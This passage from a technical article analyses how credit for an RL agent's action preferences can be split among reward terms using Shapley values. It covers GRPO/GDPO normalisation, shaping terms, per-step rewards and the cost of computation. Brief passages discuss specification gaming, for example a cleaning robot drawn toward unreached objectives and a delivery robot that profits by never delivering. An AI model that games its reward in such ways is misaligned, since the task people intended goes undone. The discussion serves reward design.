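| Mixing the two actions' values | 0 | 2 |
| Removing terms from both actions | 1 | 1 |

When we mix values, the upright term receives no credit because it is the same for both actions. When we remove terms, it receives half of the difference, because without those 3 points both actions would earn 0. Mixing values is better for explaining why the agent preferred b to a, and removing terms is better for finding which terms that preference depends on. However, a mixed option may combine values that no action could produce together.

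### Normalising the total reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method for training language models on several sampled answers, also makes reward terms interact. It gives each response an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely:

advantage = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Removing a reward term changes the total, the mean and the divisor. Suppose there are two rewards, and one response scores 1 on both while another scores 0 on both. The totals are 2 and 0, and the advantages are +0.707 and −0.707. If we remove either reward, the totals become 1 and 0, but the advantages stay the same because the divisor also halves. Each reward therefore has a leave-one-out effect of 0, even though removing both would leave no learning signal. The Shapley value gives each reward half of the first response's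 advantage, or about 0.354.

The empty coalition again needs a convention, since the formula divides 0 by 0 when there are no rewards. The version in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) adds a small constant to the divisor, which makes the advantage 0.

With only two responses, GRPO's advantages show which total reward is higher but not by how much. *GDPO* points out that totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. This is much like the game that records only which action is best.

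Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. The advantage is then a plain sum, and each reward's share is the amount by which the response beats the group's average on that reward. This makes attribution easy, but training without the division worked badly in one of *GDPO*'s experiments. Over five training runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools about as accurately as with ordinary GRPO, but none of its outputs had the required format.

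Researchers have combined GRPO with Shapley values, but not to divide an advantage among rewards. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* uses Shapley values to assign credit to the responses in a group, and *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) uses them to assign credit to the candidate answers within one output.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, which NVIDIA researchers published in January 2026, calculates a separate advantage for each reward, using that reward's own mean and standard deviation, and then adds the advantages. In the example with two responses, each reward contributes 0.707 to the first response's total advantage of 1.414. Neither contribution depends on the other reward, so at this stage the Shapley values are the separate advantages.

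GDPO then normalises the sums across the whole training batch, which makes the rewards interact again. Suppose the two rewards' advantages are uncorrelated across the batch, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a response has an advantage of 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second. The divisor is 1 with one reward and √2, or about 1.41, with both.

| Rewards present | Final advantage |
|---|---|
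| First | 1.000 |
| Second | 0.000 |
| Both | 0.707 |

The Shapley values are 0.854 for the first reward and −0.146 for the second. The second reward's share is negative, even though the response was exactly average on it, because including that reward increases the divisor.

A designer can avoid this by using the divisor computed from the full set of rewards for every coalition. The shares are then 0.707 and 0, and they still add up to the advantage used in training. This resembles keeping the policy fixed. It explains the training signal the model received but does not predict the signal it would receive without one of the rewards. The same method works for ordinary GRPO.

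*GDPO* reports better results than GRPO in most of its tests. The table gives results for two 1.5-billion-parameter models. One was trained to call tools, and the other to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The mathematics results are for AIME, a difficult competition.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
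| Tool use: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME: accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME: answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |

The tool-use results are averages over five runs. On AIME, GDPO made answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, while GRPO's accuracy fell by more than 6 percentage points.

A later comparison was much less favourable. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained two other models on mathematics with several methods. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks.

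| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| Add the rewards, then normalise | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Normalise each reward, then add | 38.8% | 45.4% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% |

In mathematics, GDPO left both models less accurate than before training, although nearly all their answers stayed within the length limit. On tool use, it was slightly more accurate than adding the rewards first. The results suggest that separate normalisation did not cause the drop in mathematics, since the method without its batch step did almost as well as adding the rewards first. The batch step may be the cause, but *GDPO* found that training sometimes failed to converge without it. The two papers also started from different models, and neither isolates the cause.

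DVAO, which Jiang and colleagues propose, is designed to make the rewards interact. It subtracts the group average from each response's weighted total reward, then divides the result by the sum of the rewards' weighted standard deviations. When two responses score 1 and 0 on both rewards, DVAO gives the same advantages as GRPO, and removing either reward again leaves those advantages unchanged.

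## How far the attribution is unique

Shapley's theorem gives exactly one division for each game, but the same preference can be modelled as more than one game. In the earlier example with two reward terms, the agent's 3-point preference divides into 6 and −3 if the policy stays fixed, and into 2 and 1 if the agent re-optimises. Both are correct Shapley values, because the theorem does not determine which game to use.

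The shares are unique once the game is given. In general, the list of reward terms isn't enough to determine them, because there can be more than one reasonable way to turn the list into a game. Knowing only the total reward isn't generally enough either, since the shares can also depend on how the designer split that total into terms.

The same problem arises in explaining predictive models. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that many methods rely on Shapley's theorem but give different answers because they use the model and its training data differently. In one test, they used a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes from only three of the ten available features. One method, which scores a set of features by averaging the model's predictions over the patients who match on those features, gave credit to all seven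 unused features. Another, which replaces each absent feature with a fixed baseline value, gave them none. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the data, so that no two patients matched, the first method gave all ten features equal credit.

The first method belongs to a family that, according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), has become standard. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that the shares are unique, but only for a given model and rule for switching features off.

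### Other ways to divide one game

Even for a single game, the attribution depends on which axioms the designer accepts. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes two families of rules that average marginal contributions. Random-order values satisfy efficiency, meaning that the shares add up to the total, but may make some orders of the players more likely than others. Semivalues treat all players alike but need not satisfy efficiency. The Shapley value is the only rule in both families.

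Weighted Shapley values are random-order values without the symmetry requirement. The designer gives each term a priority, separate from its weight in the reward, and divides each unanimity component m(T) among the terms in T in proportion to their priorities. *On weighted Shapley values* (Kalai and Samet, 1987) extended the idea to allow priorities of zero.

In the re-optimised two-term game, the components are 6 for term 1, 5 for term 2 and −8 for the pair. If term 1 has three times the priority of term 2, it is assigned −6 of the −8, so the shares become 0 for term 1 and 3 for term 2. A higher priority lowers term 1's credit because the two terms are dividing a loss. Across all random-order values, term 1's share can be anything from −2 to 6.

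The Banzhaf value is a semivalue that weights every coalition equally and does not satisfy the efficiency axiom. With three reward terms, each of a term's four marginal contributions has a weight of one quarter.

The Owen value is for terms that come in groups. The groups join in a random order, and all the terms in one group join, also in a random order, before the next group starts. In the earlier example with progress, safety and energy, suppose the designer groups safety and energy as constraints. Progress can then join only first, where it adds 6, or last, where it adds 7, so it receives the average, 6.5.

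| Rule | Progress | Safety | Energy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 7.00 | 3.00 | −4.00 | 6.00 |
| Weighted, progress having double priority | 7.17 | 2.58 | −3.75 | 6.00 |
| Banzhaf | 7.25 | 3.25 | −3.75 | 6.75 |
| Owen, safety and energy grouped | 6.50 | 3.25 | −3.75 | 6.00 |

The rules differ by at most 0.75 points for any term, and all rank the terms in the same order. In the two-term example, switching from one game to the other moved each share by 4 points. It is therefore usually better for a designer to consider the choice of game before the choice of rule.

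Groups can also contain smaller groups. *Explanation with the Winter value* (2022) uses an extension of the Shapley value for nested groups to explain passenger satisfaction on a metro line, where 24 criteria are grouped by time of day and section of track. The lander's reward has a similar structure, with fuel penalties for two kinds of engine and several kinds of shaping.

### Raising all the weights together

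The Shapley value adds each reward term at full weight in a single step. The economists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley studied a different rule, which adds all the players gradually and at the same rate. For reward terms, this means raising all the weights in proportion from zero to their full values, and crediting each term with the part of the change in preference that comes from its own weight.

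Let D(w) be the preference for action a over action b of an agent that behaves optimally for the weights w. The Aumann–Shapley share of term i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ wᵢ × ∂D/∂wᵢ dt, with the derivative taken at the weights tw.

This share equals the term's reward difference explanation (RDX), even though the agent can re-optimise at every point on the path. Nobody appears to have published this result for reward terms, but the proof is short.

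1. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number t multiplies the return of every policy by t, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that such scaling never affects which policies are optimal. The policy π that is best for w is therefore best for tw.
2. Suppose π is the only optimal policy and the task has finitely many states and actions. Every other policy then falls short by some margin, so π stays optimal if one weight changes slightly.
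3. Near tw, the preference is therefore the sum of each weight times Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b), where Qᵢ is term i's action value under π. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is this difference, and it is the same for every t above 0.
4. The integral of a constant from 0 to 1 is that constant, so Aᵢ = wᵢ[Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b)], which is the RDX.

At t = 0 every policy is optimal, but a single point does not affect the integral.

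The best policy has to be unique only in the states the agent can reach after a or b. Ties there are harmless if the tied policies have the same value on every term, but otherwise they leave the share undefined. In the two-term example, when term 1 has a weight of 0.8, the two outcomes after a are equally good. The RDX is 4.8 and −3 if the agent goes on to the first outcome, and −3.2 and 5 if it goes on to the second. Both pairs add up to 1.8. Scaling the weights doesn't break the tie, so the preference has no derivative anywhere on the path.

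The RDX is therefore what we get when the policy is fixed, and also when the agent may adapt but the terms grow in proportion. The Shapley value differs because it is computed from rewards that include some with missing terms. The usual contrast, in which the RDX assumes a fixed policy and the Shapley value lets the agent adapt, is incomplete because it leaves out this difference.

Sundararajan and Najmi state which axioms separate the corresponding methods for predictive models. Both methods satisfy linearity and symmetry, assign nothing to an unused feature, and do not depend on a feature's units. The gradual method also satisfies proportionality, which means that if a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the shares are proportional to the inputs. The one-step method instead satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if a model's output never falls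 as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its share. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ with inputs of 5 and 1, the gradual method divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, while the one-step method divides it into 170 and 46.

Proportionality matters for rewards because a designer can list the same term twice. If two identical terms have weights of 5 and 1, the agent responds only to their combined weight of 6, and it seems natural to give the first five times the credit of the second. The RDX always divides credit this way.

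### What counts as an absent term

Setting an absent term's weight to zero can create rewards that no designer would use, such as the lander's fuel penalties alone. Each absent term can instead take its weight from a reference reward, such as an earlier version of the same reward. The terms' Shapley values then add up to the change in preference from the reference reward to the current one.

Suppose the designer of the two-term agent started with weights of 0.5 and 1.5, then changed both to 1 and retrained the agent.

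| Weight of term 1 | Weight of term 2 | Best return after a | Return after b | Preference for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 12 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 8 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The preference fell by 2.5 points. Raising the first weight lowers it by 2 if that change comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so term 1's share is −1. Term 2's share is the average of −2.5 and −0.5, which is −1.5. With zero as the baseline, the same agent gave shares of 2 and 1. The signs differ because those shares explain why the agent prefers a, whereas the negative ones explain why it prefers a less than it used to. Labreuche and Fossier's maritime patrol needs both kinds of explanation, because its commander may ask why a ship has a high priority or why its priority has recently risen.

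A reference reward can also keep some terms at their current values. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a baseline with the same age as the applicant, so that only features the applicant can change receive credit. Similarly, a reference with the lander's current landing and crash rewards would give those two terms no credit and divide the change among the terms the designer is willing to adjust. Every coalition would then still reward landing. However, every share depends on the reference, and there may be no obvious one for a reward that the designer has never revised.

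Finally, an absent term could contribute its average reward on every step instead of zero. This doesn't change the agent's preferences if every episode has the same length, but it can if some actions lead to longer episodes than others.

### Splitting a term

Researchers have counted four, eight and nine terms in the lander's reward. An agent's behaviour depends only on the total, so these lists can describe the same agent. But its Shapley values may depend on which list we use.

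If the designer splits term 1 of the two-term example into two equal parts, action a yields either 5, 5 and 0 or 0, 0 and 8 on the three resulting terms, and action b yields 2, 2 and 3.

| Terms present | Preference for a |
|---|---|
| One half of term 1 | 3 |
| Both halves | 6 |
| Term 2 | 5 |
| One half and term 2 | 3 |
| All three | 3 |

Splitting term 1 into two halves lowers term 2's share from 1 to 2/3, although the agent, its reward and its preference stay the same. After the split, term 2 adds 5 points if it comes first, 0 if it comes after one half of term 1 and −3 if it comes last. Each position is equally likely, so term 2's share is the average of these three values.

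If we split term 1 into more equal parts, term 2's share keeps falling, to about 0.27 with ten parts and toward 0.2 as the number of parts grows. If we split both terms ever more finely, term 2's share approaches −3, its value in the RDX. Sundararajan and Najmi explain why for predictive models. When we add many small pieces in a random order, the features all grow at nearly the same rate, so the Shapley value approaches the Aumann–Shapley result.

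The other rules respond to the split differently.

| Rule | Term 1 before | Term 2 before | Both halves after | Term 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| Banzhaf | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Owen, halves grouped | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| RDX | 6 | −3 | 6 | −3 |

Under the Banzhaf value, the two halves always receive the same combined credit as the original term. When we add their shares, the values of coalitions containing only one half cancel out, leaving the average effect of adding both halves. But term 2's share still changes, and the total drops to 2.5.

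The Owen value restores the original shares because the two halves of the split term enter together, either before or after term 2, so term 2 adds either 5 or −3, as it did before the split. However, the designer has to know which terms belong together. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which three inputs, each equal to 1, are multiplied together, with a baseline of 0. Each input receives 1/3 under the ordinary Shapley value. If an explanation method first divides the credit between the third input and the product of the other two, the shares become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Grouping reward terms can change the shares in the same way, so the attribution then depends on how the designer groups the terms instead of how the designer splits them.

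A designer could easily justify grouping the lander's two leg terms, since they reward the same kind of event and share a coefficient. For other terms, a sensible rule is to list separately only those whose weights the designer would consider changing separately. The shares then at least correspond to decisions someone could make.

### Moving reward between terms

The designer can also change the split without adding any terms. Suppose the designer of the two-term agent counts 2 of the points for action b under term 2 instead of term 1. Action b then earns 2 points under term 1 and 5 under term 2, instead of 4 and 3, and the total is still 7. The RDX changes from 6 and −3 to 8 and −5, and the re-optimised Shapley values change from 2 and 1 to 4 and −1. Someone who sees only the total reward cannot tell which split is right, so the total alone does not determine any term's credit.

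There is one kind of transfer that leaves every share alone. Let Φ(s) be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. A potential-based shaping term pays

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

when the agent moves from state s to state s′. The lander's position term works in nearly this way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a term preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any other added reward may change it unless one makes further assumptions about the task. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

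Adding up the discounted shaping rewards shows why the policy survives. The potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving, so over an episode of N steps only the two ends remain:

Σ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), where t runs from 0 to N − 1.

The sum is −Φ(s₀) if either the last potential is zero, or the episode never ends, potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. The shaping term's action value in state s is then −Φ(s) for every action. This value cancels when we subtract one action value from another, so the term's RDX is zero.

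The same is true if the agent re-optimises. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) proves that shaping lowers the optimal value of every action by Φ(s), and notes that the identity also holds for any fixed policy. The proof works for any starting reward, so it applies to each coalition. Adding the shaping term never changes a preference, so the term is a null player and its Shapley value is zero. For the same reason, the designer could subtract F from one term and add it to another without changing any share.

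This cancellation requires the potential to depend only on the state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes an extension in which the potential also depends on the action. The shaping term's value is then −Φ(s, a), so it contributes Φ(s, b) − Φ(s, a) to the preference for a over b. If the designer hints at action a by giving it the higher potential, the shaping term appears in the RDX as a reason against a. An agent trained this way has to add the potential back when it chooses, so an explanation of its choices must include the added potential too.

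### When shaping earns credit

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed how the guarantee fails when an episode ends in a state with a non-zero potential. In his example, an agent can finish in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a starting potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 109.9 and 990, so the agent chooses the state with no reward. The shaping term deserves credit for this choice because it contributes 980.1 points to the preference. Grześ's solution is to treat the potential of the last state as zero, even when the episode ends only because time has run out.

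The requirement that the final potential be zero is easy to miss. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot with a shaping term based on the robot's distance from its next objective. The paper cites the 1999 guarantee as holding for any choice of potential. But because episodes last 40 steps, the guarantee also depends on this requirement, which the paper's definition of the shaping term does not include. Without it, the robot has a small incentive to finish near an objective it hasn't reached.

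Lunar Lander's shaping terms depart from the exact form in two ways. First, the code computes them as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 receives an extra 1% of the new state's potential on every step. The position potential is −100 times the distance from the pad, so a craft hovering at a distance of 0.5 loses half a point per step, more than the 0.3 penalty for firing the main engine. Second, the code replaces the whole reward on the last step, so the final potential does not return to zero. These departures may partly explain why the shaping terms dominated in Juozapaitis and colleagues' landers. With exact shaping and accurate term values, those terms would have had reward differences of zero.

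A designer can use an exact shaping term to test the learned values. The term's true RDX is zero in every state and under every policy, so any nonzero result is a measurement error.

A shaping term with a share of zero may still have helped in training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) proves that shaping has the same effect on a learner as adding the potential to its initial action values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much those initial values can matter. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal, and they used the true optimal values as the potential, which should be ideal guidance. When all the action values started at −1 or 1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, it converged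 quickly but took much longer to settle, which starting at 0.01 fixed.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that on a humanoid robot, potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but were much less sensitive to scaling. This fits the theory that an exact potential-based term preserves the optimal policy at any weight.

The zero share comes from a game that assumes optimal behaviour for every coalition. If the designer instead trained an agent on each coalition for a limited time and compared the results, a shaping term that helped the agent learn could receive a good deal of credit.

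### Rewards paid on every step

A constant reward affects a choice when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. If a term adds c to the reward on every step, its contribution to a preference is c times the difference in the expected discounted number of steps.

Suppose the delivery robot's 10 points for being switched on came on every step until delivery instead of once. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would be worth 395 points over the 50 steps of the short corridor and 634 over the 100 steps of the long one. The term would then favour the long corridor by 239 points, outweighing the 4.8 points by which delivery favours the short one. The robot would earn even more by never delivering. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the same reversal in tasks that end at a goal, where changing a penalty on every step to a positive reward makes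 every optimal policy avoid the goal.

Müller and Kudenko relate constant rewards to potential-based shaping. A constant reward of c equals a shaping term whose potential is c/(γ − 1) in every state. If an episode ends, its final potential must be zero, and a constant reward that is also given on the last step breaks that condition. If every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to the return whichever action the agent chooses, so it gets no credit.

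Replacing an absent term with its average has the same side effect. If an energy term averages −0.2 points per step and rewards are not discounted, the replacement subtracts 1 point from a five-step route and 2 points from a ten-step route. The replacement therefore favours the shorter route by 1 point, even though the term is supposed to be absent.

Adding constants to the reward terms can also move credit between them without changing the agent. A designer might write safety as −1 for each collision, or as +1 for each step without a collision and 0 for a step with one. The second version is higher by 1 on every step. If the designer also subtracts 1 per step from the progress term, the total reward stays the same. But in the delivery robot's comparison of a 50-step route with a 100-step one, the safety term's RDX for the short route falls by 23.9 points and the progress term's rises by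 the same amount.

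## Computing the values

The re-optimised game needs a trained agent for each of Lunar Lander's 512 coalitions except the empty one, whose preference is always 0. Training is partly random, so researchers usually repeat it with several seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator. Ten seeds per coalition would take 5,110 training runs. At an hour per run, that is about seven months on one machine, and each extra reward term roughly doubles the time.

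The fixed-policy game needs only a single run with nine value outputs, one for each term.

Training takes up nearly all the computation in the re-optimised game. Once the agents are trained, a designer can compare any two actions in any state, and each term's Shapley value is an average of only 256 marginal contributions. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* enumerates every coalition for groups of up to eight responses and samples orders for larger groups, but it calculates coalition values with a formula instead of by training. The simplest way to reduce the training needed for a reward is to merge terms. MO-Lunar-Lander, with four terms, needs only 150 runs in total for ten seeds.

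### Sampling random orders

A designer can also estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of orders of the reward terms. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits this method for general games to Castro and colleagues (2009).

1. Draw an order of the terms at random, with every order equally likely.
2. Add the terms one at a time, and train an agent for each new coalition unless an earlier order already produced it.
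3. Record how much the preference changes as each term joins.
4. Repeat for m orders and average each term's changes.

The standard error of a term's estimate is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the term's marginal contributions across orders and m is the number of orders sampled. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, note that the same sampled order can be used to estimate the value of every player, which here means every reward term.

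To keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, a designer can choose m in three ways:

- normal approximation, for δ = 0.05: m ≥ (1.96σ/ε)²
- Chebyshev's inequality: m ≥ σ²/(δε²)
- Hoeffding's inequality: m ≥ r² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where r is the range of the term's marginal contributions.

Suppose σ is 2 points, r is 10 points, and the designer wants the estimate to be within 1 point with 95% confidence. The last column gives the average number of different coalitions, out of 511, that the sampled orders would pass through.

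| Method | Orders | Coalitions to train |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 16 | 102 |
| Chebyshev | 80 | 306 |
| Hoeffding, one term | 185 | 435 |
| Hoeffding, all nine terms | 295 | 482 |

Castro and colleagues relied on the normal approximation. Maleki and colleagues object that it is exact only as the sample grows without limit, and that its error in a finite sample is unknown because marginal contributions can follow any distribution. The other two inequalities hold for any number of orders. The last row uses an argument from *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), which adds up the players' chances of error so that one guarantee covers them all.

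With nine terms, sampling enough orders to meet that guarantee saves only 6% of the training, so the designer might as well train every coalition. Sampling saves more when the reward has more terms. Twenty terms form over a million coalitions, but 185 orders would pass through at most 3,516 of them.

Maleki and colleagues also propose stratified sampling, which divides the marginal contributions into similar groups and samples each group separately. The groups could be based on how many terms are already present. In the earlier example where the designer split term 1 in half, term 2 adds 5, 0 or −3 points depending only on its position. Averaging one sample from each position gives term 2's exact share, 2/3 of a point, whereas a few random orders could easily miss a position.

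### Noise from the seeds

Every order that passes through a coalition reuses the same result, so sampling more orders does not remove the noise in the trained agents. If the preference varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s, an average over k seeds has a standard error of s/√k. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such averages, so with independent seeds its standard error is √2 × s/√k. With s at 3 points and ten seeds, this is 1.34 points, which is too large to distinguish a leave-one-out effect of 1 point from noise.

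The Shapley value is less noisy because it averages over many coalitions. If all 511 results have independent errors of the same size, each share has a standard error of about 0.20 points with ten seeds and 0.64 with one. A designer who can run only one seed per coalition, or 511 runs in all, could therefore still get useful shares. The sum of the shares is less reliable because it equals the preference of the agent trained on all nine terms, and any error in that preference is split equally among the shares. Extra seeds are therefore best used on that agent first.

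Using the same seeds for every coalition can reduce the noise further. Two agents then start with the same network parameters and face the same starting positions, so a lucky start may raise both results and cancel when we subtract them. If results from the same seed have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of a marginal contribution becomes

√(2(1 − ρ)) × s/√k.

A correlation of 0.5 would lower the 1.34 points to 0.95. The correlation may be much weaker in practice, because agents trained on different rewards soon behave differently and collect different data. The designer can measure the correlation from a few pairs of runs.

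The designer can also keep only the best runs, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) did in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* after training 30 agents for each algorithm and environment. Keeping only the best runs brings the results closer to the optimal behaviour assumed in the game's definition, but makes them depend on how many runs the designer tries.

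### One policy for every coalition

A designer can avoid training a separate agent for each coalition by giving one policy the reward weights as an input. Each training episode uses new weights, and the agent learns to act well for whichever weights it receives. A coalition is then a weight vector with zeros for the absent terms. These policies usually expect weights that sum to 1, so the weights for a pair of lander terms would be ½, ½ and seven zeros. The designer would double the resulting preference to return to the original scale.

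Training one model instead of several can save a lot of time. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a language model to balance harmlessness and helpfulness in proportions stated in the prompt. Training took 8.95 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 101.94 hours for eleven separately trained models, and the single model performed as well or better.

The main risk for Shapley values is that they require reward weights that rarely occur in training. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with seven reward terms to make simulated characters and a robot imitate recorded motions. They drew the weights uniformly from all combinations that add up to 1. A weight of exactly zero therefore has probability zero, and a given term receives at least 90% of the total weight in only one episode in a million. Weights close to a leave-one-out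 coalition are much more common, since a given term receives less than 1% of the total in about 6% of episodes. The policy therefore has to extrapolate most for single-term coalitions, each of which counts for one seventh of the average that gives its term's Shapley value.

The remedy is to include the coalitions' own weight vectors in training, though some may still need more training than others. Lee and colleagues found that concentrating on balanced weights worked well when the two objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, but badly when they were humour and helpfulness. Their method shifts training toward the weights on which the current policy scores worst. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) addresses a related problem, in which a network gets worse at weights it has not been trained on recently. The solution there is to train the network on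 each sample with both the current weights and a random earlier set.

The training data can also narrow the coverage of reward weightings. Some methods relabel an episode with the trade-off that the agent achieved instead of the one requested. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a simulated hopper that falls within a few dozen steps. Relabelling then replaces every weighting requested during the episode with the narrow trade-off that the falling hopper achieved.

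Even a policy trained on varied weights may not respond to them properly. de las Heras Molins and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each term's weight and the return the agent collected from it, where 1 means that the return always rises with the weight. In Tetris, the correlations for the three terms were between 0.70 and 0.87. In the game Snake, they were 0.96 for the death term, −0.16 for food and −0.66 for corpses. Standard performance measures did not reveal the problem. An optimal agent never collects less from a term when that term's weight rises and the others stay fixed, so a designer can run a similar check before trusting the coalition values. (The Snake experiment changed several weights at once, so its negative correlations are strong signs of failure but not proof.)

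A conditioned policy may also be worse than a specialised one. Alegre and colleagues found that an agent with fixed weights learned faster and still had a small lead after about five days of training. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024) reports that earlier work had observed the same disadvantage. However, *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one network on up to nine objectives, the number of terms in the lander's reward, and found that the network outperformed ensembles of 200 networks when training data were limited. A shortfall affects an action preference only if it differs between the two actions.

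### Combining stored policies

A designer who has trained a few agents can reuse their term values for other coalitions. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call such values successor features. For a stored policy π, they give the value of π under any coalition C as a weighted sum. No policy can exceed the optimal value, so

Q*_C(s, a) ≥ max Σ wᵢQᵢ^π(s, a),

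where the maximum is over the stored policies and i runs over the terms in C.

Generalised policy improvement uses this comparison to define a new policy, which picks the action with the highest such value in every state. Barreto and colleagues proved that the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy if the term values are exact. Running the new policy and measuring its return can therefore give a tighter lower bound.

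For example, suppose we store two policies for the corridor robot. One is trained on progress alone and jumps the pit in corridor A, gaining 13 points for progress and losing 8 for safety. The other is trained on safety alone and stands still.

| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Preference for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best stored policy | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Generalised policy improvement | 10 | 11 | 1 |
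| Optimal policy | 10 | 11 | 1 |

The combined policy assigns a value of 10 points to walking around the pit and then pursuing progress, so it does not jump. The first row also shows why lower bounds on action values are not enough. The bound for A is too low, which makes the preference for B too high, so the difference between two lower bounds need not be a lower bound on the true difference.

The upper bound from Adamczyk and colleagues, the weighted sum of the terms' separate optimal values, can be used with a lower bound to limit the preference for A over B. The preference is at least A's lower bound minus B's upper bound, and at most A's upper bound minus B's lower bound. This range may be too wide to determine a share's sign.

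The published guarantees are also loose. Errors of up to ε in the stored values can lower the new policy's value by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), so with γ at 0.99, an error of 0.1 points can lower it by 20 points. Barreto and colleagues give a second bound that grows with the distance between the coalition's weights and the nearest stored weights. For a lander trained on all nine terms with weights of 1, removing one term gives a distance of 1. Since the reward for landing is 100 points, this bound allows a loss of at least 20,000 points.

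In practice the method does much better than that. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach four targets and tested it on eight others. Each of the 12 targets had its own reward term, and each task gave a weight of 1 to one term and 0 to the rest, as a single-term coalition does. Training on one target also improved performance on the others, including those the arm had never trained on.

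*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) treats the combined policy as a function of the state and the weights. A designer can therefore query it just as they would a conditioned policy, but its quality depends on which policies are stored.

### One step from a single agent

With only one stored agent, generalised policy improvement becomes ordinary policy improvement. The designer takes the term values of the agent trained on the full reward and sums the values of the terms in C. The new policy chooses the action with the highest sum in each state. MacGlashan and colleagues' influence metric uses a similar one-step shortcut.

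To get the coalition's value, the designer must run the new policy in a simulator after each of the two actions being compared. These runs require no further training. Adding up the original term values for the two actions instead would only reproduce the reward difference explanation (RDX).

One step of policy improvement is enough for the corridor robot. The trained robot's progress value for jumping is 13, so the improved policy jumps when progress is the only reward term. The game then gives the correct shares of 1.5 for safety and −0.5 for progress.

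The shortcut can fail when a better route requires several changes in behaviour. Suppose the robot had to back up before it could jump, and the trained robot would still walk around the pit after backing up. Judged by its term values, backing up would appear to waste time, so the improved policy would never jump and the designer would again conclude that safety contributed nothing.

The result also relies on accurate values for actions the trained agent has learned to avoid, which it has tried least often in recent training. Replaying an old training log, as in *D'BEAST*, has a similar weakness.

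### Learning the shares with a network

Neural networks can also learn to predict Shapley values directly. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, developed FastSVERL, which does this for state features. One network estimates the coalition values, with the missing features masked. Another predicts the shares φᵢ by minimising the average of

[v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ]², where i runs over the features in C,

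over sampled coalitions. The sampling probabilities are chosen so that the exact solution is the Shapley value, after a final correction makes the shares add up to the total. Because the network takes the state as input, it can explain new states without repeating the calculation.

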